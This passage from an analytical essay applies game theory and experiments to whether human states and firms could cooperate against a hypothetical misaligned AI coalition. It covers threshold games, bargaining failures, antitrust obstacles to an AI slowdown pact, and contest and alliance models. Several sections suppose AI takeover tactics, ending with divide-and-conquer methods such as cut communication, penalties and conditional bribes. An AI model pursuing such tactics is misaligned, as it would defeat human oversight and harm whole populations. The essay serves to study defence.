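| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Players beyond the limit gave more than the zero that theory predicts, but many stopped once they had bought the cheap chips. Their pledges were mainly meant to encourage others, while players within the limit mostly pledged what they meant to give.

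A warning may come in time to narrow the range. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with a version of Milinski's game in which players could make proposals and pledges. Nine of ten groups reached the target when they knew it was $120. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only three of ten paid in that much. When groups learned halfway through that the target was between $108 and $132, seven of ten paid in at least $120, though with so few groups this improvement could be chance. Only two of those ten paid in the $132 that would have made them completely safe, which was $22 per player. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, made almost no difference.

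Nobody can say even roughly how much effort containing misaligned AI would take, so the AI case looks more like the bottom row of the table than the top one. The threshold may also rise, because an AI coalition that gains resources becomes harder to contain. These experiments suggest that research on how much defence is enough would do more for cooperation than research on how bad a takeover would be. However, even the smallest possible loss in the 2012 experiment was large enough to justify paying. Many people doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe at all, and the experiment didn't test that kind of uncertainty.

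### Does a common enemy unite people?

Since the 1950s, many studies have found that hostile groups start to like each other when they face a common enemy. According to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev at their 1985 Geneva summit whether the Soviet Union would help the United States if aliens attacked it. Gorbachev was puzzled but said it would.

*Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews several explanations, from game theory and related experiments, of why a common enemy may lead people to cooperate. A threat may make each player's effort more critical to success, or conflict between groups may change how people behave within them. In a contest, players may form a coalition against another player. People may also treat the enemy of their enemy as a friend.

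The first explanation suggests that an intelligent enemy should unite people better than a natural disaster. A storm's path doesn't depend on who has prepared, so defences against it add up, while an intelligent enemy looks for the least defended spot. In the model in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, the value of defence against a natural threat is the sum of everyone's efforts, and the value of defence against an enemy is the smallest effort anyone makes. Replacing the natural threat with an enemy changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, as in the first two tables above.

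De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, add that an intelligent attacker makes a difference only if the players set up their defences first and in plain sight, so that the attacker can see who has none, and only if the attacker cannot commit to striking at random. This effect would be weaker if human groups kept their defences against AI secret, if a misaligned AI chose its targets at random, or if its early thefts looked like ordinary crime.

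Experiments with people mostly support the idea that threats encourage cooperation. *Effects of social vs asocial threats on group cooperation* reports that threats from another group produced more cooperation than natural threats, especially when the risk was low. In *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation*, 105 people in groups of three chose how much to give to a public good, and those under threat of electric shocks free rode less. We can't infer much from either result about states that have years to calculate and whose leaders may doubt that the threat is real.

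A stronger threat can also reduce cooperation. De Jaegher (2019), in *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, models two players defending something they share. As the threat gets worse, each player's contribution matters more if the other player contributes too, but a player who defends alone achieves less. The result depends on the cost of contributing and on how unequal the players are:

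| | Contributing is expensive | Contributing is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Similar players | Joint defence becomes possible | Joint defence becomes less certain |
| Very unequal players | The strong player gives up | The weak player joins in |

When two similar players face a mild threat and defending is a heavy burden, neither defends. Under a worse threat, they would lose so much by failing to act together that joint defence becomes stable, provided each trusts the other. When defending is a light burden, both defend against a mild threat even without trust, because defending alone is still worthwhile. A worse threat makes defending alone futile, so a player who doubts the other may stop defending.

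When players are very unequal, the strong one may at first defend alone while the weak one contributes nothing. If the threat grows and defence is cheap, the weak player joins in because its help is now valuable enough. If defence is expensive, the weak player still stays out, and the strong one stops too because it can no longer achieve enough alone. Similarly, a superpower that had protected everyone from misaligned AI might retreat to guarding only its own networks just as the danger became serious. When players are only moderately unequal, a growing threat may split them at first but unite them later.

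An enemy can also adapt. In *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*, De Jaegher (2017) finds that when the level of threat can change, a harsher threat promotes cooperation only if the defenders' efforts depend very little on each other. Efforts to contain misaligned AI depend heavily on each other, because one leak can undo everyone else's work.

People are also less likely to join a common defence if they have an easy way out. *Fight or flight?* reports experiments in which people's decisions to join depended on what they would lose, economically and socially, by leaving. Nobody could leave a world that misaligned AI had taken over, but a state might believe that it could seal off its own networks or make a separate peace. Even if that belief were wrong, it could keep the state out of a common defence.

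## Why is it hard for rival groups to agree on terms?

Groups that all want a common defence still have to settle who pays for it, who commands it and who gets what afterwards. Wars show that groups don't always find deals that suit everyone, though Christiano expects them to in time. Because fighting destroys things, both sides would do better to agree to divide the prize roughly as a war would have divided it.

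Suppose states A and B both claim something worth 100 units. A would win a war 60% of the time, and each state would lose 20 units by fighting. War is then worth 40 units to A and 20 to B on average, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 80. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that such deals exist under very broad conditions, and asked what could keep rational leaders from finding one. His main answers were that leaders may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or may be unable to commit to a deal. He found a third explanation, that the stakes cannot be divided, less convincing.

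### Bluffs and broken promises

Private information means facts about one side's strength, costs or aims that the other side cannot check. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, each would lose 20 by going to war, and A doesn't know whether B's chance of winning is 40% or 70%. A weak B would accept 20 units, but a strong B would hold out for 50. If A offers 50, B accepts either way and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A gets only 10 on average. Once A is more than about 57% sure that B is weak, A does better on average with the low offer, even though it may start a war. A strong B can't prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same.

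Rivals would have an incentive to mislead each other in any pact on sharing compute. If each state had to contribute in proportion to the chips it owned, it would gain by understating its stock, and if votes depended on contributions, it would gain by overstating what it put in. Pooling defences is harder still, because a state that wants help has to show where its networks are weak to rivals that may later want to attack those networks.

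A commitment problem can prevent a deal even when neither side has secrets. Suppose B is building an AI system that will cut A's chance of winning a war from 60% to 20%. B promises A half of the prize, which both prefer to a war today. But once B's system is running, a war would be worth nothing to A after its losses, so B could break its promise and leave A with almost nothing. A war today is worth 40% of the prize to A after its losses, so A attacks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, describes commitment problems as the more dangerous of Fearon's two obstacles and the risk of pre-emptive war as significant.

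Members of a pact on compute would have many chances to break it. The state that hosts a shared data centre could seize it, and the state that learns most from joint research could leave with what it has learned, unless technical safeguards prevent these actions. Members of a common defence would also wonder how the strongest member might use it once the AI threat had passed.

States can easily divide compute by splitting the chips or taking turns, but they can't easily divide command of a common defence in an emergency. Fearon thought rivals could usually get around an indivisible stake by trading concessions on other issues or by drawing lots. But drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result, and a loser that could still win by force has a reason to fight, so the commitment problem returns.

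A hostile AI coalition makes it somewhat easier for human states to agree, because they would lose more by fighting each other. If a war would let the AI side take another 10 units from each state, the deals that both states prefer to war would give A 30 to 90, rather than 40 to 80. A would also have to be 67% sure that B was weak, rather than 57%, before it risked a low offer. But a wider range of acceptable deals gives the two states more to haggle over.

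### What private information costs

Two parties can miss a good deal even when neither is considering a fight. In the simplest case, a seller owns one object that a buyer may want, and each knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other. Either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if the possible values overlap, so that a trade may or may not be worthwhile, no procedure, whether haggling, sealed bids or mediation, can produce a trade every time the buyer values the object more.

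Suppose one state has spare compute that another wants to rent for its defences. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. They can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and, if the buyer's price is higher, trading at the midpoint. Each side then does best to shade its price:

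seller's price = 2/3 × cost + 1/4

buyer's price = 2/3 × value + 1/12

A seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, though a trade would have gained them 0.2 in total.

If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6, or 32/192. With the gap of 1/4, the average gain is 27/192, so the two states realise 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. They miss seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones.

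Rival groups struggle to agree on terms because each can gain by misstating how much a deal is worth to it. *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, explains that a buyer and a seller will each report their value truthfully only if each can expect to keep the entire gain from trade, which together requires twice what the trade produces. An outsider could pay the difference, but states bargaining over a common defence have no rich outsider to do so.

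The loss can be larger than in this case. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best voluntary procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. The problem can disappear if both sides know that a trade is worthwhile. For example, if the buyer's value is always above 0.6 and the seller's cost is always below 0.4, they can fix a price of 0.5. Losses per trader also shrink towards zero in markets with many buyers and sellers. A firm renting ordinary compute may have such a market, but a few great powers negotiating over their strategic reserves do not.

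### Many parties, each with a veto

Agreeing on a public good, such as a common defence, gets harder as more parties are involved. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a proposal that needs everyone's consent, where each party alone knows how much the proposal is worth to it. They proved that, under mild conditions and when the parties' values are independent, the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile proposal approaches zero as the number of parties grows. They also constructed an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that agreeing is efficient.

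States can fail to fund a defence that is worth more than it costs, because each can gain by hiding how much it values the plan. Suppose a defence costs 100 units, and each of 100 states privately values it at either 3 units or nothing, with equal probability. The defence is then worth about 150 units in total. States that admit to valuing it pay 2 units each, and the plan goes ahead if at least 50 of them do. If a state that values the defence expects the others to be honest, admitting this gives the plan a 58% chance of going ahead and the state an expected gain of 0.58 units. If it claims not to care, the chance is still 50%, and its expected gain is 1.5 units because it pays nothing. Every state that values the defence therefore lies, and nobody funds it. With more states, each state's answer would affect the outcome even less.

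Vetoes make agreement hard because a state that can refuse will not pay more than it claims the defence is worth to it, which gives it a reason to understate that value. National governments avoid this problem by taxing people whether they consent or not. Being able to exclude states that don't pay also helps, because a state that pretends not to value the defence then has to go without it. For example, states could share warnings about AI attacks only with those that pay. But denying a poorly defended state a repair it needs may leave an opening through which misaligned AI can reach everyone.

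The theorem may be too pessimistic about AI, because the values states place on defence would probably not be independent. If most rich countries with large data centres were alarmed, another such country could not credibly claim to see no danger. A few great powers could also fund most of the defence, so the other states' answers would matter little.

### Waiting for someone else to give in

Parties that agree on what to do may still delay while they argue over who bears the burden. The economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen modelled this in 1991. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* is about governments that let debt and inflation grow even though everyone knows that taxes must eventually rise. In the model, the delay hurts two groups, and the first to give in pays the larger share of the taxes. Neither knows how much the delay hurts the other, so each holds out in the hope that the other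 will give in first. Economists call this a war of attrition. The group that the delay hurts more eventually accepts terms that it could have had at the start.

In a simplified version, the two sides are alike and know each other's costs. Let D be the extra burden on whoever gives in, and c the cost to each side of another month's delay. Waiting a month is worth the cost only if the chance that the other side gives in during that month is at least c/D. In equilibrium, each side gives in with just that chance, so the average delay in months is about

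D / (2c)

Suppose two states are arguing over who will pay an extra $12 billion for a joint defence, and each month without it costs each of them $0.5 billion. They can expect to argue for a year and lose $6 billion each, so their combined loss equals the $12 billion in dispute.

If the AI coalition is still small and a month's delay costs each state only $0.1 billion, the average delay is five years. The expected waste is again $12 billion, but only if the coalition doesn't grow in the meantime. If it does grow, it will be more expensive to contain after five years, so the states may argue longest when acting would be cheapest.

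### Christiano's remedies

In Alesina and Drazen's model, the two groups don't delay if they split the burden equally. Christiano relies partly on a similar idea. He suggests that people who want flexible influence could divide the proceeds of joint projects fairly and decide later what to do with them. They could also hold lotteries that concentrate influence in fewer hands, or let members vote down certain uses of shared resources.

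Suppose each of the 99 human groups in the example puts its 1% of the world's resources into a pot, and one group, chosen at random, wins everything. The winner can face the AI coalition with 99% of the world's resources and doesn't have to bargain with other human groups. Each group's expected share is still 1%, so a group that values resources strictly in proportion to their amount loses nothing by entering.

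Few groups value resources that way. A state with 1% of the world can feed and protect its people, and it couldn't do 99 times as much for them with 99%. Suppose a group's satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, so that four times as much is only twice as good. Keeping 1% gives it a satisfaction of √0.01, or 0.1. Entering the lottery gives it an expected satisfaction of 1/99 × √0.99, or about 0.01. Such a group would rather give away nearly 99% of what it owns than enter.

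A group that doesn't mind risk may still refuse to enter the lottery because of who might win. Suppose that without the lottery, every group would lose a tenth of its holdings to division, so each has something to gain by entering. Suppose also that 33 of the other groups are this group's enemies, and that the chance of one of them winning is one in three. The group should then refuse if an enemy's victory would do it harm worth more than 30% of its present holdings, on top of the loss of its stake.

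Christiano also suggests that groups gather resources for a later lottery and, before anyone knows who will win, bargain over what the winner will do. Each group could promise to look after the losers if it won, but the winner would hold 99% of everything, and nobody could force it to keep its promise. He acknowledges that many of these arrangements work much better among people with similar preferences or who trust each other. Lotteries therefore seem more useful among friendly firms or small states than between hostile powers.

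Dividing joint gains equally is less frightening, but the parties have to know what the gains are. Suppose a joint project earns 100 units, and A could have earned 40 alone and B 30. The joint gain is 30, so A should get 55 and B 45. If A convinces B that it could have earned 50 alone, the gain appears to be only 20, and A gets 60. Splitting the whole 100 equally would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but a state that could earn 60 alone would refuse.

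Rival groups may find it easier to agree if they start with equal ownership. *Dissolving a partnership efficiently*, a paper on co-owners who want to part, shows that shared ownership often makes an efficient voluntary agreement possible where Myerson and Satterthwaite's single owner could not reach one. Suppose two states each own half of a data centre, and the value of the whole centre to each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both report their values, and the state with the higher report pays the other a third of that higher figure and takes the whole centre. With values of 0.9 and 0.3, the first state pays 0.3 for a half that is worth 0.45 to it and 0.15 to the other. Sellers tend to exaggerate value and buyers to understate it, but neither state knows which it will be, so each does best by reporting honestly.

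This rule can still leave a state worse off in a particular case. If two states value the whole asset at 0.9 and 0.8, the second is paid 0.3 for a half share worth 0.4 to it, so both states must be bound by the rule before they learn the result. The rule also works only for things that one state can buy from another, such as compute, and no state can buy out its neighbour's share of a common defence.

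Letting groups vote on how shared resources are used could reassure those that fear what others would do with them. But if every group can veto every use, even a widely supported plan can fail. If 99 groups each have an independent 95% chance of approving a plan, the chance that all of them approve it is only 0.6%. The plan would almost certainly pass by majority vote, but a group that expected to be in the minority might never join. A compromise would be to limit vetoes to a few feared uses, such as turning a joint defence against a member, and let a majority decide the rest.

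### When agreement may be illegal

Competition law may be another obstacle for companies that can agree on terms, since it exists partly to stop rivals from making agreements. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably in public. Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They consider the slowdown an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

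*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers suing over the pact built their case almost entirely on public statements, through which they allege the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which the subscribers cite as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting work, which the subscribers cite as evidence of intent.

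The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but a company that does so risks losing customers to the others. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the subscribers are right about the law, companies may not agree to share the sacrifice by slowing down together. Their claims are unproven, but the subscribers are seeking triple damages, which could make company lawyers cautious about even much more modest cooperation. The threat of a lawsuit would not deter misaligned AI systems from making plans together.

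Officials have good reason to be suspicious, because a real safety pact and a cartel can look alike from outside. In both, competitors agree to release less than they otherwise would. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity. The Trump administration called their request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley ruled out any exemption, but *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that other senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill.

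The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law allows agencies or courts to weigh safety benefits against lost competition. If that is right, an agreement on the pace of development would be much riskier legally than, say, a shared list of security flaws.

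Several of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. The letters would give companies some comfort if they came quickly, but they wouldn't stop private customers from suing.

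## How much is unity worth in a contest?

Groups that can't agree on a joint defence may still each put some effort into resisting misaligned AI. Economists study how much weaker such separate efforts are with contest models, formulas that turn each side's effort into its chance of winning or its share of a prize. The best-known formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If humans make a total effort of H and the AI side makes an effort of A, then

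humans' chance of winning = H / (H + A)

The contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort is a ticket. Effort can be money, compute or anything else a side uses up, and the loser doesn't get it back.

### Ten groups against one AI

Suppose the AI side and a united humanity both value the prize at V, and each unit of effort costs one unit. Each side adds effort until another unit would cost more than it gains. An extra unit of human effort raises the humans' chance by A/(H + A)², so united humans stop when

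V × A/(H + A)² = 1

and the AI stops when

V × H/(H + A)² = 1

Both conditions hold only if H equals A. Each side then spends V/4 and wins half the time.

Now suppose humanity splits into n groups that would share the prize equally. A group that adds a unit of effort raises everyone's chance, but it counts only its own stake of V/n. It stops when

V/n × A/(H + A)² = 1

The AI's condition hasn't changed, so the AI now makes n times as much effort as all the humans together, and the humans' chance of winning is

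1/(n + 1)

Ten groups therefore win one time in eleven. Together they spend less than 1% of the prize's value, while the AI spends about 8%. Being divided saves humans a lot of effort, but their expected gain, net of what they spend, still falls from 25% of the prize to about 8%.

A stake of V/n makes sense if the prize is something groups must divide, such as land or compute. Survival is different, because one group's survival doesn't use up another's. If each of ten groups values victory as much as the AI does, they win half the time even when divided. But a united humanity would count all ten stakes and win ten times out of eleven, so division still greatly reduces humanity's chance of winning.

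The AI side may be divided too. If it consists of m factions that would share the prize and free ride on each other, n human groups win with probability m/(m + n). Ten human groups facing four AI factions would win about 29% of the time.

### When effort gets more expensive

Division does less damage if each group's effort becomes more expensive as it does more. Suppose the cost is half the square of the effort, so that the next unit always costs as much as the effort a group is already making. With n equal groups, each makes an effort of H/n and stops when

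V/n × A/(H + A)² = H/n

The two n's cancel, and a single AI with the same cost function stops adding effort when V × H/(H + A)² = A, so H again equals A and humans win half the time, however many groups there are. Free riding makes each group do less, but sharing the work makes the effort easier, and the two effects balance exactly.

Division costs nothing here compared with a single human actor that has the AI's costs. A united humanity could do better by spreading the work over the same ten groups without free riding. The chances of beating a single AI would then be:

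| Cost grows with | Ten divided groups | Ten groups acting as one |
|---|---|---|
| effort | 9% | 50% |
| effort to the power 1.5 | 32% | 68% |
| the square of effort | 50% | 76% |
| the cube of effort | 68% | 82% |

An AI can spread its work too. If it runs m copies that all serve one aim and don't free ride, its next unit of effort costs A/m rather than A. Under square costs, divided humans then win with a chance of

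1/(1 + √m)

With 100 AI copies, the humans' chance of winning is again one in eleven, and adding more human groups doesn't raise it. If ten human groups acted as one against the 100 copies, they would win about 24% of the time.

These results bear on an old dispute about whether small groups beat large ones. The economist Vilfredo Pareto imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. He expected the one to fight hard for it and the thousand to resist weakly. Olson made a similar claim about groups in general, which economists call the group-size paradox.

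Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, showed that the claim depends heavily on how quickly the cost of effort grows. If it grows faster than the square of effort, larger groups win more often even when their members have to divide the entire prize. If it grows more slowly, larger groups can still win more often, provided enough of the prize is a benefit that all members enjoy in full. The closer the cost comes to growing with the square of effort, the smaller this part of the prize needs to be.

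Esteban and Ray consider it normal for costs to rise faster than effort. A person who gives more hours to a cause has fewer left, and lenders won't finance a political campaign without limit. The costs of human attention and expertise probably rise this way. But an AI side that can rent servers at a market price may have costs roughly proportional to its effort, at least until it uses a large part of the world's supply.

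Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, emphasise a different cost, which is that of providing the shared good to more people. If this cost hardly changes with group size, larger groups should do better, because they have more resources and are more likely to include a few very interested and well-equipped members. For example, a software patch costs about the same to write whether ten states use it or a hundred, while guarding every data centre costs more with each state that joins.

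Esteban and Ray also proved that when members must divide the whole prize, each member of a larger group ends up with less than each member of a smaller one. A state might therefore prefer a small alliance, even if a larger one had a better chance against the AI.

### Increasing returns

Unity is also worth more if large holdings are more productive than small ones. Suppose an actor's influence grows as its resources to the power 1.5, so that four times the resources bring eight times the influence. The AI coalition holds 10% of all resources, and humans hold the rest in 90 groups of 1%. The coalition's influence is 10^1.5, or about 31.6, and each human group's is 1. The coalition therefore has 31.6 out of 121.6, or 26% of all influence. If humans pool their resources, their influence is 90^1.5, or about 854, and the coalition's share falls to less than 4%.

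| How humans divide their 90% | AI's share of influence |
|---|---|
| 90 groups of 1% | 26% |
| 9 groups of 10% | 10% |
| 2 groups of 45% | 5% |
| 1 group of 90% | 3.6% |

Nine blocks of 10% are enough for parity, as Taylor's theorem implies, and most of the benefit of unity comes from reaching that size. But the damage from staying smaller can build up. If each side's share of influence becomes its share of resources in the next round, the influence of an AI facing 90 groups rises from 26% to 66%, and then to 96% a round later.

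In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai expects AI to make size more valuable. Large firms can already spread fixed costs over more output and attract more users to their networks, but they stop growing when the trouble of coordinating employees outweighs these advantages. Copies of one loyal AI would avoid most of that trouble, so Wei Dai expects that firms staffed by them could grow much larger. A country might even put its whole economy under one AI to outcompete countries that refused to.

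In the comments on Wei Dai's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah accepted this for agency costs, the losses when workers want something different from their employer, but said communication costs would remain. In his experience of large companies, the difficulty was understanding a large and complex plan, not disagreeing with it. Wei Dai thought communication costs were much smaller than agency costs, and Shah later became more convinced that agency problems were the larger ones. Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had remarked that even people with identical values may coordinate poorly.

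Larger firms would help humans reach the block size that Taylor's theorem requires, but they would do little to unite the blocks, since loyal AI workers don't settle conflicts between their employers.

Shah worried that this growth would entrench authoritarian governments, since whoever oversees the AI would gain power over everyone else. Wei Dai pointed out, as a reason to doubt the economic argument, that many intellectuals once believed on theoretical grounds that Soviet central planning would outperform markets.

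### Defeat one at a time

Divided forces are especially weak if an opponent can fight them separately. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of battles in which every fighter can shoot at any enemy. Each side's losses per minute are proportional to the other side's numbers. Lanchester's square law states that, if the fighters are equally good, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant.

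Suppose a force of 10 fights a force of 7 until the smaller one is gone. The difference between their squares is 100 − 49 = 51, so √51, or about 7.1, of the larger force survive. They can then narrowly beat a second force of 7, with √(51 − 49), or about 1.4, left. If the two forces of 7 had fought together, they would have outnumbered the 10 by 4 and won with √(196 − 100), or about 9.8, left.

Under the same law, an AI with a strength of 10 could beat 90 groups with a strength of 1 each if it fought them one at a time. Each victory lowers the square of its strength by 1, so after 90 battles it still has a strength of √10, or about 3.2. It would lose to all 90 at once. An AI with a strength of 1 would use itself up against the first group, so the danger depends on the AI side being larger than each group it attacks.

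If fighters can only fight one against one, both sides lose equal numbers, and division doesn't matter. The force of 10 beats the first group of 7 with 3 fighters left, then loses to the second group. Attacks on computer networks may fit neither version, because an attacker can try a stolen password on a thousand targets and lose nothing when most attempts fail. The defenders can also warn each other about attacks they have seen, which makes the AI's next victory harder.

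### What real groups do

People in experiments put in much more effort than these models predict. *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which individuals and groups of four competed for prizes. In theory, a group should spend as much as an individual. Both spent more than predicted, but groups spent substantially more than individuals, and even more when their members could punish each other.

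*Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports the same overspending in most of the experiments it reviews. A 2015 draft of the review reports that groups of four spent up to five times the predicted amount, with very little free riding, and up to nine times the predicted amount when members could punish free riders.

Large groups also do better than Olson expected. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, three people competed against five for a prize that the winners would share equally. The model predicted that the group of three would win about 63% of the time, but the group of five won more often. Larger groups were also more likely to win in all the other such experiments he found. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports experiments in which groups of up to 100 people, without an opponent, managed to provide a public good even though each member's contribution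 hardly mattered.

Overspending only partly makes up for division. If ten groups spend five times what the first model predicts and the AI responds in its own interest, their chance of winning rises from 9% to about 20%. United humans would win half the time without overspending.

It is also unclear whether states would behave like the students in these experiments. Sheremeta discusses possible causes of overspending, including the pleasure of winning, confusion about the game, generosity and loyalty to one's group. Perhaps few of these apply to a finance ministry, and none to an AI working for it. Human groups that like winning could just as easily waste effort fighting each other. In another set of experiments, members of a group cooperated better when they could talk, but the groups spent more on fighting each other.

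### Allies and the spoils

Fighting on the same side gives states less than it may seem, because each ally still chooses its own effort. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, worked this out for two allies against one opponent. Suppose states A and B face an AI, all three value the prize at V, and costs are linear. In the following table, the gains are shares of V after subtracting the cost of effort:

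| What A and B do | Chance that A or B wins | Gain for each state | Gain for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fights for itself | 67% | 11% | 11% |
| Ally and split the prize | 33% | 11% | 44% |
| Ally, then fight over the prize | 20% | 3% | 64% |
| Choose their effort as one | 50% | 12.5% | 25% |

An alliance that splits the prize peacefully gives each state exactly what it would have got by competing alone. Each ally is competing for only half the prize and hopes the other will make the effort, so the AI gains most from the alliance. If the allies expect to fight each other after winning, each expects to keep only a quarter of the prize and makes even less effort. They gain from joining forces only if they act as a single coalition.

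In the model, A is equally unhappy to lose to B or to the AI. If A would much rather lose to B than to the AI, then fighting separately and contributing to a victory that B may later exploit are both less wasteful for humans than they appear in the first row.

Konrad calls the general result the paradox of alliance formation. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010), a survey of these models, explains that the economist Stergios Skaperdas and others found that two players ally against a third only if their joint effort is worth more than their separate efforts added together. Human groups might meet this condition if one could find flaws in software while another controlled the servers that needed repair. But Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, found that meaningful alliances form only when the members' efforts complement each other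 moderately. None form if the efforts are too easy to substitute or depend too heavily on each other.

Members of a large alliance can also have an incentive to leave. Suppose ten players share a prize peacefully, so each gets 10%. In Bloch's model, a player that leaves and fights for the whole prize can expect 81% if the other nine stay together and free ride on each other, but only 1% if they split up and everyone fights alone. The alliance is therefore safer if each member believes that leaving would make it collapse, but relying on that belief is risky when the alliance also faces an AI.

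Wartime allies have often turned on each other once they no longer feared the enemy. Ke and colleagues mention the quarrels between Britain and France over compensation from Germany after the First World War, and the start of the Cold War after the Second. Bloch cites an early count in which only 27% of allies fulfilled their commitments, but later researchers who checked the exact terms of each treaty put the figure at about 75%.

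Ke and colleagues tested their model with students, telling some pairs that they would split a prize equally and others that they would have to compete for it. Former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did, and pairs expecting this fight made less effort against the common enemy. According to PsyPost's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window*, allies together made only half as much effort as their opponent.

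In a later experiment, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) let allies choose between sharing peacefully and fighting. The allies fought each other more often when the peaceful split was unequal, and this again weakened them against the outside enemy. Promises not to attack each other made no difference when nobody could enforce them. States joining forces against AI would have good reason to agree beforehand on how to divide the gains, and to bind the strongest member to that agreement.

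Some experiments are more encouraging. Sheremeta describes one in which two defenders could ally against an attacker who saw their decision before acting. Theory predicted that the alliance would raise the defenders' payoffs but make a successful attack more likely. Payoffs did rise, but successful attacks became rarer. In another experiment, people who chose their alliances tried harder than people whom the experimenters had assigned to one.

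### An AI side that starts small

The Tullock contests above don't limit what either side can spend, but Christiano's AI starts with only 1% of the world's resources. Suppose the prize is everything in the world and the AI can spend at most its 1%. United humans then win 90% of the time, and ten divided groups win 68% of the time. With 99 divided groups, humans win only 1% of the time, because each group has so little reason to contribute that together they spend about 0.01% of the world's resources, and the AI can outspend them 99 to one.

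This seems to contradict Taylor's argument, in which the same 99 groups keep 99%. In the contest with a shared defence, each group gets only a small part of the benefit of its effort, whereas each of Taylor's groups competes for its own share. If all 100 players in Tullock's contest fight separately for the whole prize, each has a 1% chance, and a human group wins 99% of the time. But the players would then use up nearly everything they own, a total of 99% of the prize's value, fighting each other.

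In a more general version of Tullock's formula, each side's effort is raised to a power r. A lower r means that effort has less influence on who wins and chance has more. With no limit on effort, ten divided groups beat the AI 24% of the time when r is one half, compared with 9% when r is 1. Nobody knows which value of r would suit a conflict with AI, or whether one number could describe a struggle that included hacking, trade and persuasion.

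The contests also happen only once, with both sides choosing their effort at the same time. A real conflict might last for years, so humans could contribute more if they noticed early enough that they were losing. The AI side could adapt as well, and it could use some of its resources to pay some humans to stand aside.

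## How can a united outsider set its opponents against each other?

An AI coalition with 1% of the world's resources may be able to stop its opponents from cooperating, even though it could never buy them all out at a fair price. Spoiling cooperation often takes far fewer resources than paying for what the cooperation was worth. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009), a law and economics paper, examines third parties who would lose if two players cooperated. It compares how they can use sabotaged communication, bribes and penalties to prevent cooperation in a stag hunt and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

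In the earlier stag hunt, each state should contribute to defence only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will. Cutting communication between the two states may be enough to bring their confidence below that. If the outsider can also impose a penalty of half a unit on any state that contributes, perhaps by attacking its banks, each state has to be 87.5% sure. A bribe can cost the outsider even less. Suppose it promises each state slightly more than 1 unit for holding back, payable only if the other state contributes. Holding back is then better for each state whatever the other does, so neither contributes and the outsider owes nothing.

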